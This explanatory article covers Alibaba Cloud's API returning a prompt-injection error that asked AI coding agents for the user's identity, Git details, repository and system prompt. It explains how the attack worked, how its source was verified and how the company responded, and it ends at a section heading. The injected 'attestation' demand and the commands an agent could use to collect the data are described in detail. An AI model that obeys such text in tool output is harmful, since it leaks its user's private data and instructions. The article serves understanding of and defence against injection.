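# Alibaba Cloud's prompts to AI agents asking for local data, December 2026

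## How can a cloud service's error message give orders to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by running commands and calling tools, reading each result before it chooses its next step. Software developers use agents to write and test programs, and for related chores such as managing computers rented from a cloud provider like Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing business of the Chinese group Alibaba. An agent that manages machines there reads a lot of text from Alibaba Cloud's servers, and that text reaches the model by the same route as the user's instructions. Prompt injection exploits this. Someone puts an instruction in material that the model receives as data, such as a web page, an email or an error message, and the model may follow it.

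### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent on a laptop to list the company's cloud servers. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls, asks the user for permission and passes results back. The model produces only text, so when people say that it "ran a command", it wrote the command and the harness ran it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to its coding agent, describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

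For this job the harness runs a command-line tool (CLI), a program that people control by typing commands. Alibaba Cloud's official CLI is open source and manages more than 300 of the company's services. Alibaba Cloud promotes it for AI agents as well as people, because a model can write the commands and read the results without a graphical interface.

1. The harness puts together a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, the list of available tools and the developer's sentence, and sends it to the model.
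2. The model answers with a tool call, here the command `aliyun ecs describe-instances`. ECS is Alibaba Cloud's name for its rented virtual servers.
3. The harness checks its permission settings, asks the developer if they require it, and runs the command.
4. The CLI builds a web request to the provider's API, the interface through which programs use the service, and signs it. The signature is a code that the CLI computes from the request and a secret key. The provider holds the same key and repeats the calculation, which tells it which account sent the request and whether anyone altered it on the way.
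5. The API replies in JSON, a plain-text format made of labeled fields. Normally the fields describe the servers. If something has gone wrong, they hold an error code and a message.
6. The CLI prints the reply, and the harness adds the printed text to the conversation. This text is the tool output. Error messages are tool output just as much as successful results are.
7. The harness sends the conversation, now longer, back to the model, which either writes another command or answers the developer.

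*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, followed by the latest tool output. The cycle ends only when the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call, and by then it may have made hundreds of calls. The developer who asked for a list of servers may therefore never see most of the text the model read.

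The signature in step 4 protects the provider from forged requests but doesn't restrict what the provider sends back. A command that lists servers should return a list of servers or a reason for the failure, but the error message field can hold any text, and the harness passes it on.

### Why the model can take data for an instruction

Before a model processes a prompt, software converts the text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model receives them as a single sequence, whose maximum length is called the context window. According to Anthropic, this window holds the conversation so far, file contents, command output and system instructions together.

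The system prompt contains an agent's standing instructions, usually including its rules and a list of its tools. Some products split this material among several messages. In Codex, Bolin explains, it includes general instructions for the particular model, definitions of the tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, and rules on when to ask the user for permission. Users can add their own instructions. Much of Codex's standard text is public because OpenAI publishes the program's source code, but a company's additions may describe its internal projects and working rules. An outsider who obtained the full system prompt would learn what the agent can do and what its owner has told it to avoid. The model can repeat the prompt without opening any files, because the text is already in the context window.

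The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A visitor types a fragment of a database query into a website, the website pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as code. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining prompt injection* that language models have no equivalent boundary, since their instructions and their data are both text. The programmer Willison (2025) writes that models are "incapable of considering the source of the tokens" because everything is joined together before they process it.

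Current agents do give the model information about where a passage came from. Codex attaches a role to each message, and the roles have an order of priority, with system messages at the top, followed by those of the developer, the user and the model itself. Tool output arrives as a separate type of item. OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024 to train models to rank a developer's rules above a user's requests, and both above text from third parties. Such training can teach a model to give weight to the source of a text, but it can't guarantee that the model will always do so. A database that receives its query separately from a visitor's text won't run that text, however it is worded, whereas a model's respect for labels is a learned tendency that the wording can affect. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, gives the example of ARTEX, a framework for testing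 computer security with AI. It explicitly marked tool output as untrusted, and the model carried out an injected command anyway.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, usually to extract its system prompt or get around a rule about what it may write. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who never uses the agent places an instruction in content that the model will later fetch for someone else, who bears the consequences.

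Direct injection became known first. According to Rijo, the company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it "command injection". That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that a line telling a model to ignore its previous directions could override a translation prompt, and Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" a day later. Greshake and colleagues (2023) named the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, which showed that text in retrieved content could take over applications the attacker had never accessed. In a two-stage attack on a search assistant built on GPT-4, they hid a short instruction in the middle of a complete Wikipedia article and tied another instruction to a particular search query.

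An instruction in a cloud provider's error message is a form of indirect prompt injection. The typical attacker is an outsider who plants text in a page or mailbox that belongs to someone else. When a provider writes instructions into its own replies, the text instead comes from a company the user chose to deal with, over a connection the user meant to open. The mechanism inside the model is the same in both cases, whether or not the author meant harm.

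### Why an agent might act on an error message

Error messages often contain legitimate instructions, such as to log in again, install a missing component, or correct a misspelled region and retry. A coding agent that ignored them would be of little use. When a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests, for example, the model may respond to that one request by running the tests, reading the error output, finding and editing the relevant files, and running the tests again. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode*, a help page for the CLI, describes a setting that makes use of this behavior by giving agents each error in a structured form, with its cause and the next step to take, so that they need fewer attempts.

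A blanket rule against following error messages would therefore break ordinary work. The model has to tell a useful repair hint from an instruction unrelated to the task, often from the text alone. Attackers have disguised instructions as error messages. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) relays researcher Adnan Khan's description of an attack against the software project Cline, which used an agent to sort incoming problem reports. An attacker could get the agent to run commands of their choosing by filing a report whose title imitated a tool error and included an instruction to install a helper program before doing any further work.

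A person who gets an odd error while listing servers will probably stop at a request for an email address or a description of the current project. Complying would mean looking up each item, and the effort alone gives time for doubt. An agent can collect the same items in seconds. Anthropic states that Claude Code can read the files in the project folder, can read others with permission, and can run any command that the user could run. On a developer's computer that usually puts several kinds of information within reach:

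- **Environment variables** are named values that the operating system hands to each program when it starts. Developers use them for settings, such as which AI model to use, and often for passwords and access keys too. One command prints them all.
- **Git settings** belong to Git, the program with which most developers track changes to their code. They include the name and email address that Git records with each change, and the address of the online repository where the code is kept.
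- **Configuration files** hold the preferences of individual programs. The agent has its own, and so does the Alibaba Cloud CLI, which can save sets of login credentials for several accounts.

An agent can use the same command line to read this data and to send it elsewhere in a web request. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Coding agents that call outside services commonly have all three.

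Whether a person sees the command before it runs depends on the harness. Claude Code's manual mode asks the user before each shell command, so a user who reads the question before approving it can notice that a request for a server list has turned into a search through Git settings. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, an automatic classifier does most of the checking and blocks actions it rates as risky, so detecting the change is left to the model and the classifier.

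### What the two sides of the connection know about each other

A program that sends a web request normally includes a user-agent string, a short label that gives its name and version. The term predates AI agents and is unrelated to them; web browsers send the string too. Services use it for statistics and troubleshooting, and a server can also use it to answer the same query differently depending on which program sent it.

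The user-agent string doesn't prove who sent a request, because anyone can copy it. According to Alibaba Cloud's documentation, the CLI adds `AlibabaCloud-AIMode/enabled AlibabaCloud-Agent-Skills` to the string when AI Mode is on, and users can rename the second part or turn the addition off. The addition requires version 3.5.0 or later, but Cornelißen gives 3.3.4 as the version in the December 2026 case. A server can determine from the older CLI's string that the sender claims to be the CLI, but not whether a person or an AI agent typed the command.

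The client has much firmer evidence about the server than the server has about the client. TLS, the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https", relies on certificates. A certificate is a file in which a certificate authority, an organization that the user's computer already trusts, confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a certain domain name. The server must prove during the connection that it holds the matching secret key, and encryption then keeps anyone along the route from reading the traffic or changing it unnoticed. If the certificate for `aliyuncs.com`, the domain of Alibaba Cloud's API, is valid, the reply came from a system that can act for that domain. This may not hold if somebody has added another authority to the computer's trusted list, as some employers do to inspect staff traffic, because a machine between the client and the server can then issue certificates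 that the computer will accept.

A certificate identifies the domain an agent has connected to, but not who wrote a particular reply or why. It also does not make the reply safe to obey, as The Hacker News noted in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). An agent can use the official tool, reach the right domain and verify a genuine certificate, and still receive an instruction that its user would never have approved.

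At the start of December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's servers had answered ordinary requests from its official CLI with prompts directing the AI agent running the tool to send back its own operating instructions and data from the user's computer. The company described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such prompts.

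## What did Alibaba Cloud's servers send?

The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, had an AI agent look up his Alibaba Cloud resources through the official CLI. Cornelißen writes that the agent queried storage, virtual machines, databases and billing, and got normal responses for about an hour.

### From the first failures to the forum post

The calls began to fail during the night before Tuesday, 1 December 2026. Cornelißen doesn't give a time zone. If he means Chinese time, which is eight hours ahead of UTC, midnight fell at 16:00 UTC on Monday, 30 November (17:00 in Berlin and 11:00 in New York), and a log kept in UTC would show the first failures under 30 November.

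The Hacker News lists four services that started returning errors: compute (the rented servers), databases, billing, and identity, which controls what each person or program may do in an account. One path to object storage, which keeps files such as images and backups, kept working, so the developer's internet connection was working and Alibaba Cloud had not blocked his computer entirely. Because such different services failed together, the cause was probably something they share, such as the systems that receive API requests.

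Some of the calls returned a long English text written for an AI agent. ZengLeiPro described it on V2EX on 1 December, along with tests that suggested it came from Alibaba Cloud's own servers. The company acknowledged a day later that its anti-abuse system had returned a prompt.

James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger published the same text, with the same error code and demand, about 40 minutes before ZengLeiPro's queries failed, according to Cornelißen. Kettle's AI testing tool had received it from a target in a private bug-bounty program, in which an organization pays invited outsiders to find security flaws. Cornelißen considers a link between the two cases unconfirmed. If Cornelißen's timing is right, though, the text already existed when ZengLeiPro's queries failed, so nobody wrote it specially for him.

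### The structure of the text

The reply was 7,153 bytes of JSON, enough for roughly 1,000 words of English at about one byte per character. An ordinary error message needs only a code and a sentence or two. Much of the content would have made no sense to a person who had typed the command by hand, because it asked for things a person doesn't have, such as a system prompt and a list of tools.

The text described the sender as an "analysis proxy". A proxy is a server that passes traffic between two others, so an agent could conclude that a checkpoint had stopped its request on the way to the real service. The central sentence was "The analysis proxy requires a client attestation payload." A payload is the data that a request carries. In computer security, attestation usually means that a device proves what software it is running, often with a signature from a key locked inside its hardware.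 The published lists of demands include no such proof. An agent would just write down the details, and a dishonest one could invent them. But the word "attestation" made the demand look like a routine security check.

To satisfy this attestation request, the agent had to repeat its original query and attach data from the user's computer. It had to send both in a POST, the type of web request programs normally use to submit data, to an address under `/secure/` on the same Alibaba domain. The agent was already exchanging messages with that domain, so the address would have given it little reason for suspicion.

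According to the text, an agent that didn't comply would get the error `403 CLIENT_UNCLASSIFIED`, while one that did would get a header that unlocked its later requests. The number 403 is the standard web code for a request that a server understands but refuses to carry out. `CLIENT_UNCLASSIFIED` is not part of the standard, and suggests that the server could not identify the type of program making the request. Headers are labeled lines sent with a web request, such as the user-agent string.

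Programs go through a similar exchange when they log in to a service. The service refuses a request, the program sends a password or key that the service and the customer have already agreed on, and the service returns a temporary token, which the program attaches to everything it sends afterwards. The attestation request instead sought information about ZengLeiPro, his computer and his agent, and it came after his CLI had been working with its credentials for an hour. A model that has seen many logins could easily mistake the request for another login step.

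### What the agent was to hand over

A normal query needs very little information apart from the credentials saved on the computer. Alibaba Cloud's overview of the CLI gives a sample command for listing servers, which contains the service, the operation and a region such as `cn-hangzhou`. ZengLeiPro noted that his queries needed none of the details in the attestation request. The table combines the items that The Hacker News and Cornelißen list.

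| Item demanded | What it reveals | Does a cloud query need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Login name on the computer | Often the developer's real name, or part of it | No. The signature on a request identifies the account. |
| Email address in the Git settings | A private or work address, which may also appear in the history of public software projects | No. |
| Public IP address | The approximate location, and the internet provider or employer's network | The server needs an address to reply to, but it already sees the one that the connection comes from. |
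| Cloud provider, region and instance ID, if the agent runs on a rented server | Where the customer runs its agents, including any use of Alibaba Cloud's competitors | No. A query specifies the region of the resources it asks about, which need not be where the agent runs. |
| Name and version of the agent | Which AI product the developer uses | No. |
| Model, including from `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` or `~/.claude/settings.json` | Which AI company's model does the work; Alibaba develops competing models | No. |
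| Address of the code repository | The project, and often the employer or client | No. |
| The agent's task | What the developer is trying to do, possibly including confidential plans | No. The command already states which information the agent wants. |
| The agent's rules and limits | What its owner has told it to do and to avoid | No. Alibaba Cloud checks the permissions of the account. |
| Full list of tools | What the agent can do on the computer, and which other services it can reach | No. |

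Several of a customer's employees may use one account. A login name and an email address would narrow the request down to one person, and the repository address would link that person to a project. Cornelißen says the task, rules and tools together are practically the system prompt.

The CLI's optional AI Mode also gave Alibaba Cloud a much more modest way to recognize agents, by adding to the user-agent string. According to Alibaba Cloud, the setting doesn't change a call's permissions or parameters. The services therefore don't need information about which model wrote a query, or about that model's instructions, to answer it.

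The references to `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` and `~/.claude/settings.json` show that the author had Claude Code in mind. The first is an environment variable that sets Claude Code's model, and the second is the program's settings file in the user's home folder. Some developers use the variable to run Claude Code with another company's model, so its value can reveal which model they chose, while the agent's name does not. The rest of the list would apply to almost any coding agent.

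### How an agent would collect the data

Several of the items can be collected with one short command each. On a Mac or Linux computer, `whoami` prints the login name, `git config user.email` prints the email address, and `git remote -v` prints the address of the repository. Finding the public IP address usually requires a request to an outside website, because a computer on a home or office network often has only an internal address. A rented server can get its region and instance ID from the provider's metadata service, an internal address that returns information about the server.

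The model could write its task, rules and tools into the reply without running a command to look them up. A harness that asks the user before every command would therefore warn the user several times while the agent gathered data from the computer, but only once, at the final POST, if the agent sent only its system prompt.

The search could also expose secrets that the agent was not looking for. An agent that prints all the environment variables to find the name of its model also copies any passwords and access keys among them into its context window. Claude Code's settings file can also contain environment variables. The repository address can be sensitive because some developers store an access token in it. Whether any of this would have reached the `/secure/` address depends on how carefully the agent picked out the values it needed. The published list may be incomplete, as Cornelißen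 introduces it with "unter anderem" ("among other things").

### Whether anyone sent the data

ZengLeiPro supplied none of the information and never contacted the return address. Cornelißen does not record whether the agent declined by itself or the developer stopped it, so the case is poor evidence of how a model reacts to such a text. The case also doesn't show whether the threat and the reward were real. A server at the `/secure/` address might have accepted the data and unlocked later requests, or there might have been nothing there.

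The Hacker News found no sign that any other agent had returned the data, and Cornelißen writes that nobody knows whether any did. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that none did, because if an agent had complied and the promised header had worked, the agent would have finished its task and its user would have had little reason to read the log. Any reply would have gone to Alibaba Cloud's own domain, so the company is in the best position to know, but it has not said whether it received one.

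## How certain is it that the text came from Alibaba Cloud?

The text almost certainly came from Alibaba Cloud, because the company has said that its own anti-abuse system returned the prompt. When ZengLeiPro posted on V2EX on 1 December, before the company said this, readers had only his word and the tests he had run on his own computer. Those tests are still useful because they give details about the trigger that the company has not given.

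### Other ways the text could have reached the agent

Strange text in an agent's log need not come from the server that the agent called. There were four other possible origins:

| Explanation | How it would work | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented the text | The agent reports an error that no server sent | Repeat the request without the agent |
| A tampered copy of the CLI | The program prints the text itself or alters the real reply | Repeat the request from a different client |
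| Someone rewrote the traffic on the network | A machine between the Mac and Alibaba Cloud replaces the reply | Verify the server's certificate, and look for added certificates on the Mac |
| Malware on the Mac | A hidden program alters what other programs receive | Repeat the request from another computer |
| Alibaba Cloud's own servers | A system behind the company's domain answers with the text | Rule out the other four, or ask the company |

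ZengLeiPro could also have made the story up, which none of his own tests could disprove.

In 2026, it was realistic to suspect that software had been tampered with. Alibaba Cloud's *Security posture report* (2026) for March describes an attack on Axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to make web requests. Attackers took over a maintainer's account and published two malicious versions, which installed a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. The trojan kept stealing cloud access keys, database passwords and environment variables. The same report warns that attackers could hijack the distribution of Apifox, a popular Chinese tool for working with APIs, and add malicious code to its updates.

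Something similar could in principle have happened to the Alibaba Cloud CLI. The program's project page, Alibaba Cloud's *aliyun cli*, offers a downloadable installer, installation through the package manager Homebrew, and a one-line command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. Anyone able to alter that script could also alter the program it installs.

But the Axios case also shows why malware is a poor explanation for the attestation request. The trojan took the environment variables itself. Malware on ZengLeiPro's Mac could have read his login name and Git settings the same way, without getting an AI agent to collect them or showing the user a page of English. The text also told the agent to send everything to Alibaba Cloud's own domain, where an outsider could collect it only by controlling a server there or intercepting the connection.

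### What the certificate checks ruled out

The Hacker News reports that ZengLeiPro tried to find the source by repeating the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, and that the certificate was valid for the provider's API domain. This is strong evidence that nobody rewrote the reply in transit. Someone who controls a Wi-Fi router can redirect the connection to another machine, but that machine would lack Alibaba Cloud's secret key, so the program would have reported an error.

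A false certificate could still have passed the check if somebody had added another authority to the Mac's trusted list. Developers often do this when they install debugging tools to read their own programs' encrypted traffic, and then forget about it. ZengLeiPro searched his Mac and found no extra certificate that could have let anything rewrite the traffic.

Together the two checks make a network attack very unlikely. The attacker would have needed either a false certificate from an authority that Macs trust by default or Alibaba Cloud's own secret key. Either would be so valuable that it would be odd to use it to ask one developer's agent for its list of tools.

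Neither check rules out a tampered CLI, because a program can receive a genuine reply over a genuine connection and then print something else. ZengLeiPro tested for this by making the request with a client other than the official CLI. The text appeared there too, so the CLI can't have been its source. This is also evidence that the model didn't invent it. Models sometimes report results that no tool produced, but an invented error would be unlikely to reappear when another program made the request.

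### What the user-agent trigger shows

The different client received the text only when its request carried the exact user-agent string of the CLI (version 3.3.4, according to Cornelißen). Requests with slightly altered strings returned ordinary errors. This was the most informative test because the computer and network stayed the same, and the reply changed with the string alone.

Whatever chose the reply must have read the user-agent string, which travels inside the encrypted part of a web request. An internet provider or a router along the way can usually see which domain a computer contacts and how much data passes, but not the string. So only something on the Mac or at the server's end of the encryption could have reacted to a changed character in it. Since the certificate checks had found nothing decrypting the traffic on the way, the server's end was by far the more likely place.

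Cornelißen adds that the string was enough even without access keys. A request can't be signed without a key, and an unsigned request should fail. So if ZengLeiPro compared the strings without using keys, the ordinary errors were correct and the attestation request was the anomaly.

This suggests that the system that sent the text acted before Alibaba Cloud checked who was making the request, or regardless of the result. Large services often put a filter at their entry point to reject abusive traffic without using much computing power. Such a filter would also explain why several services failed together. The storage path that kept working may have had a different entry point, or its requests may have carried a different string.

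The trigger was a poor way to detect AI agents, because a person typing commands by hand into version 3.3.4 might also have received the page of instructions meant for an agent. Alibaba Cloud says its services use the AI Mode label to distinguish agent calls from manual operations, but ZengLeiPro's version was too old to add it. A newer CLI that labeled its calls as coming from an agent would have sent a different string from the one that triggered the text. Newer versions could still have triggered it if the filter also matched other strings, which ZengLeiPro had no reason to try.

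### One computer and one failed repeat

The Hacker News points out that all of these tests come from one person's machine. Malware that had altered the Mac's operating system deeply enough could in theory have given false data to every program on it, including the one that verified the certificate. Nothing in the accounts suggests this, and such malware could have got the data more easily in other ways. Repeating the request from a second computer on another connection, such as a rented server or a laptop using a phone's mobile data, would rule it out.

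A valid certificate can convince the person who runs the test, but TLS leaves no proof to show anyone else. Both ends of the connection hold the same session keys, so either could produce a convincing recording of a reply that the other never sent. Readers of the forum post had to trust ZengLeiPro, get the same reply themselves, or wait for Alibaba Cloud to comment.

One other forum user tried and could not reproduce the behavior. On its own that is weak evidence against the report, since the narrow trigger gives several innocent reasons for a failure:

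- The other user may have had a different version of the CLI. If small changes to the string restored ordinary errors, a different version number could have done so too.
- Alibaba Cloud may have changed or switched off the rule before the second attempt.
- The filter may have required something besides the string, such as an IP address that it had already marked as suspicious.

The third reason deserves the most attention. If the string alone had triggered the text for everyone, all users of version 3.3.4 should have lost access to much of their cloud at about the same time, and complaints should have followed quickly. But the press accounts go back to one developer. The Hacker News suggests that his hour of heavy use may have left some trace tied to his setup, but says the evidence doesn't settle this. If the text did come back without access keys, the server can't have recognized his account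 from those requests, though it could have recognized his IP address. Someone else could have tested whether the string alone was enough by sending it from another address while ZengLeiPro was still getting the text.

Cornelißen lists Ruohang Feng's technical reconstruction of the incident, dated 2 December, among his sources, but credits the finding about the trigger to ZengLeiPro's tests. He does not mention a second person who received the text from Alibaba Cloud.

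Alibaba Cloud could check where the text came from more easily than any forum user. The CLI's project page mentions a diagnosis service that helps developers trace a problem from an error message or a request ID, the serial number Alibaba Cloud gives to an API call. If the reply had included a genuine request ID, staff could have compared it with their own logs.

### How the company's admission settles the main question

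On 2 December Alibaba Cloud's customer service said from a verified Weibo account that a risk-control policy had blocked a user's calls through an AI agent and returned a prompt asking about the environment the task was running in. The company accepted responsibility and promised to stop. This admission was against its interest, because if the text had come from malware, a tampered CLI or an intruder in its own systems, it could have said so and looked like a victim.

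Alibaba Cloud described the prompt as its own countermeasure, which rules out the possibility that ZengLeiPro made up the incident. His certificate checks could not rule out that an outsider had broken into one of the company's servers and planted the text, because the certificate would still have been valid. After the company's admission, there is no need to suppose a break-in to explain the text.

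According to The Hacker News and Cornelißen, Alibaba Cloud acknowledged a prompt and described its purpose in general terms, which does not confirm every word of the text. The exact wording, the error code and the 7,153 bytes still come from ZengLeiPro's copy. He probably copied the text accurately, because the company's description matches it well. The admission also doesn't establish who wrote the prompt, only that Alibaba Cloud sent it.

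### The same text on another website

It matters who wrote the text because James Kettle had published a copy about 40 minutes before the failures began, in his 30 November post *The bug bounty website that tried to hack me*. Kettle has long experience of reading odd replies from servers. His PortSwigger staff profile, *James Kettle*, lists him as Director of Research and describes his work on new ways to attack websites and on automating the search for unknown kinds of vulnerability.

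Cornelißen says both versions use the code `CLIENT_UNCLASSIFIED` and call the questionnaire an attestation. Two writers might separately decide to question an AI agent, but they would be very unlikely to both choose that code and that name. The settings were quite different, however, because Kettle's AI tool was looking for security flaws in a website that had invited him to look for them.

Even without the company's statement, the overlap makes it more likely that the text came from a server. Malware on ZengLeiPro's Mac could not have sent the text to Kettle's tool, and ZengLeiPro's model could not have hallucinated an error that a stranger had already received. The overlap also means Alibaba Cloud may have been using a text that others used too. No one has confirmed a link, but three are plausible.

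Kettle's target may have belonged to Alibaba, which runs many businesses besides its cloud. A group that had written one prompt against suspicious agents could easily use it on several of its sites, which would explain the shared wording without further assumptions. The 40 minutes would then be a coincidence, or a sign that the group was introducing the measure in several places that day. The target's name would settle the question, and the return address in Kettle's copy might too, if it was on a domain that Alibaba owns.

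**The text may have come from a shared security product.** Many companies buy a filter that stands in front of their website, inspects each request and answers the suspicious ones itself. Its replies carry the customer's certificate, so they look as if they came from the customer's own servers. Two unrelated customers of one supplier could therefore send the same text. The phrase "analysis proxy" would suit such a filter, but the text was written to make an agent comply, so its wording is weak evidence of what system sent it. The triggers are somewhat better evidence. Kettle's tool had no obvious reason to present itself as version 3.3.4 of the Alibaba Cloud CLI, so the two sites probably used different rules to choose which clients to question, and a commercial filter typically lets each customer set its own rules. Alibaba Cloud itself sells such a filter, so the target could have been an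 Alibaba customer without being an Alibaba company. The same error code in agents' logs from otherwise unconnected sites, or in a supplier's documentation, would be decisive evidence.

Someone at Alibaba Cloud may have copied the text from elsewhere. Kettle's post is an unlikely source, because staff would have had to find, adapt and deploy the text within about 40 minutes. A filter rule can go live that quickly, but a large company would be reckless to change its main services' replies in such a hurry. An earlier source is more plausible. Kettle must have seen the text before writing about it, so it was already in use, and anyone whose agent visited the same site could have saved it. Both operators may also have copied it from a third source, such as a published example. Comparing the two versions character by character could help test for copying, because copied text often keeps traces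 of its origin, such as a domain name or path that makes no sense on the new site. If the versions differ only in each site's address, that would instead suggest that software filled in a template.

The questionnaire would make sense if it was first written for Kettle's situation. The owner of a website under automated attack would want to know which cloud the attacker's agent runs on, what its task is and which tools it has. A cloud provider has less use for these questions because it already knows much about its paying customers. This is only an inference from the wording, but it makes it more likely that Alibaba Cloud adopted a general-purpose text than that the text was written for users of its CLI.

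A shared operator or a shared product is therefore a more likely explanation than copying, but the published facts don't show which of the two it is. Kettle presumably knows whose website it was, but private bug-bounty programs usually forbid participants from naming the organization.

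## How did Alibaba Cloud explain it, and does the explanation hold?

Alibaba Cloud said it sent the prompt to investigate suspected automated abuse. The motive is believable, but the explanation holds only in part. The trigger the company described matches ZengLeiPro's tests only with an extra assumption, and a questionnaire that an agent fills in about itself is a poor way to tell an abuser from a customer.

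### The statement of 2 December

The company's customer service gave its explanation on the Chinese social network Weibo. The summaries by The Hacker News and Cornelißen agree on the main claims:

- A user's high-frequency calls through an AI agent set off a risk-control policy, a set of automatic rules for spotting and blocking suspected abuse.
- The policy blocked the calls and returned a prompt that asked about the environment in which the task was running.
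- The company wanted to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use and to get better at detecting abuse.
- It would use the answers only for security.

It also promised that it would take such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and that "countermeasure information will no longer be returned ..." in The Hacker News's translation.

The first promise doesn't fit the stated purpose well. A provider questions a client to find out whether it is malicious, and once the provider has conclusive evidence, it has little left to ask. In practice the promise is about blocking, which matters to customers because, by the company's own account, ZengLeiPro lost access to most of his services on suspicion alone. But conclusive evidence of abuse usually comes late, so a provider that followed the promise literally would have to tolerate a good deal of real abuse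 until then.

The second promise covers the form of the countermeasure but not the data. A later version of the CLI could collect the same details and send them without involving the model, and Alibaba Cloud would not have broken that promise. Nothing suggests that the company plans this, but a customer who objected to handing over an email address and a list of tools would want a promise about that information.

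### What the company did not say

The "environment" of the task is a mild description of what the attestation request demanded. It covers the public IP address, the cloud region, and the agent's name, model and tools, but not the email address in the Git settings, the address of the code repository, or the agent's task and rules, which are its user's instructions. Anyone who read only these summaries of the Weibo post would not have guessed that the company had asked for most of an agent's system prompt.

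Neither summary gives the number of calls that counts as high-frequency, the number of customers whose agents received the prompt, or the date the practice began. The company has not said whether any agent answered, so customers don't know whether it holds data about them that they could ask it to delete. It also hasn't explained how the same text ended up on James Kettle's target. If an outside supplier wrote the text, customers would want to know whether the supplier could read the answers too.

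Outsiders can't check Alibaba Cloud's assurance that it would use the data only for security, and "security" is a broad term. A company could keep thousands of customers' system prompts for years to train a better abuse detector and truthfully call that a security purpose.

By 7 December Alibaba Cloud had published neither a security bulletin nor a confirmation that the change was live, according to Cornelißen. Customers can't easily test whether it is live. Only one person has reported the text from Alibaba Cloud, so if it is missing from another customer's logs, the company may have removed the rule, or the rule may never have applied to that customer. Alibaba Cloud could settle the matter with a short bulletin giving the dates the rule was active, the CLI versions it affected and what happened to any replies.

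### High frequency and a single request

The usual way to control frequency is a rate limiter, which counts the requests from each account or address over a short period and refuses more once the count passes a limit. The count restarts when the period ends, so one request after a pause should get through. In ZengLeiPro's tests, however, a single request with the CLI's user-agent string was enough to bring back the prompt. The Hacker News and Cornelißen both note that the company has not explained this.

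The test results and the company's statement could both be correct if the rule has two steps. During the first hour, a system would list any internet address that sent too many calls. After that, any request from a listed address that was labelled as coming from the CLI would get the prompt, however slowly the requests arrived. The company's statement would then be true but incomplete. Other people who shared the address, such as colleagues in the same office, could also have received the prompt without doing anything unusual.

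The altered strings are harder to explain this way. If the provider had identified an address as abusive, changing one character in a label should not have affected how it treated requests from that address. The string may have affected only the wording of the refusal, while the block applied to everything from the address. A correctly signed request with an altered string would have tested this. Success would have shown that the block depended on the label, and failure that it applied to the address or the account. The press accounts don't mention such a test.

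If the rule instead matched version 3.3.4 for everybody, the company's explanation would be wrong. But there are no other complaints, so an earlier flag on ZengLeiPro's address or setup is the better guess.

It is also unclear how Alibaba Cloud knew that the calls came "through an AI agent", since ZengLeiPro's CLI didn't label them that way. The company may have inferred this from the speed and pattern of the calls, or its staff may have read ZengLeiPro's forum post. If they learned it from the post, his use of an agent may have had nothing to do with the trigger.

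Nobody outside Alibaba Cloud can judge whether ZengLeiPro's use was heavy without knowing how many calls he made and what the company's limit was. Tencent Cloud, a rival, publishes a limit for each operation of its API. For several operations on its memory service for agents, the limit is 20 calls a second, which would allow 72,000 calls an hour to each. An agent that waits for its model between commands works far more slowly. At one call every five seconds, it would make 720 an hour, spread over several services. But an agent can also write a short script that loops through every resource in an account, which can produce hundreds of calls in a minute.

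### The agents that Alibaba Cloud invites

The company partly invites heavy use by agents. In July 2026, it held a forum on infrastructure for agents at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *阿里云WAIC论坛*, an article by 赵 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the head of Alibaba Cloud's database business said there that the cloud's "first user" was changing from a person to an agent. He said agents had recently created 80% of the company's new databases of one popular type, PostgreSQL. The service had gained about 40,000 of these databases in five years, and agents then created about 120,000 in a few months.

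Another speaker described an agent asked to "make me an ordering system" for a restaurant. The agent should set up the database, assign a web address and put the site online without the user having to understand any of this. This requires calling several cloud services in quick succession and checking the state of each. ZengLeiPro's queries about storage, virtual machines, databases and billing look much like that kind of work.

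Alibaba Cloud also markets to users of Claude Code, the agent singled out in the attestation request. On 11 June it released the Meoo CLI, which puts projects made with local AI coding programs online. The announcement in 第一财经's *阿里云Meoo CLI发布 本地AI编程项目可直接部署上线* lists Claude Code first among those programs, ahead of Codex and Cursor.

Some of the company's guidance goes further and tells agents to work fast. Alibaba Cloud's *Public Network Exposure Detection & Analysis* skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads when its job is to find cloud resources open to the internet, tells the agent to start running CLI commands at once, with "no preparation, no questions, no file searching." It also forbids looking for files in the user's workspace. The attestation request, by contrast, told an agent to stop querying the cloud and examine the user's computer.

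Alibaba Cloud had reason to know the risk. Gen Agent Trust Hub's March 2026 security audit, *alibabacloud-cli-guidance*, passed the company's CLI guide for agents but listed Alibaba Cloud's API responses as a place where indirect prompt injection could enter. The company also offers a tool that, according to its *How to use AgentSecCore*, runs on the user's computer and looks for prompt injection and sensitive data before and while an agent acts. Anyone with a copy of the 7,153-byte text could run it through the tool's prompt scanner.

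The company's explanation could still be true, since a provider can want agents as customers and also need to stop some of them. But if agents create most of its new databases, automation alone is no longer suspicious, and the provider needs another way to tell abuse from ordinary use. It hoped to get one by asking the agent.

### Whether a questionnaire can detect abuse

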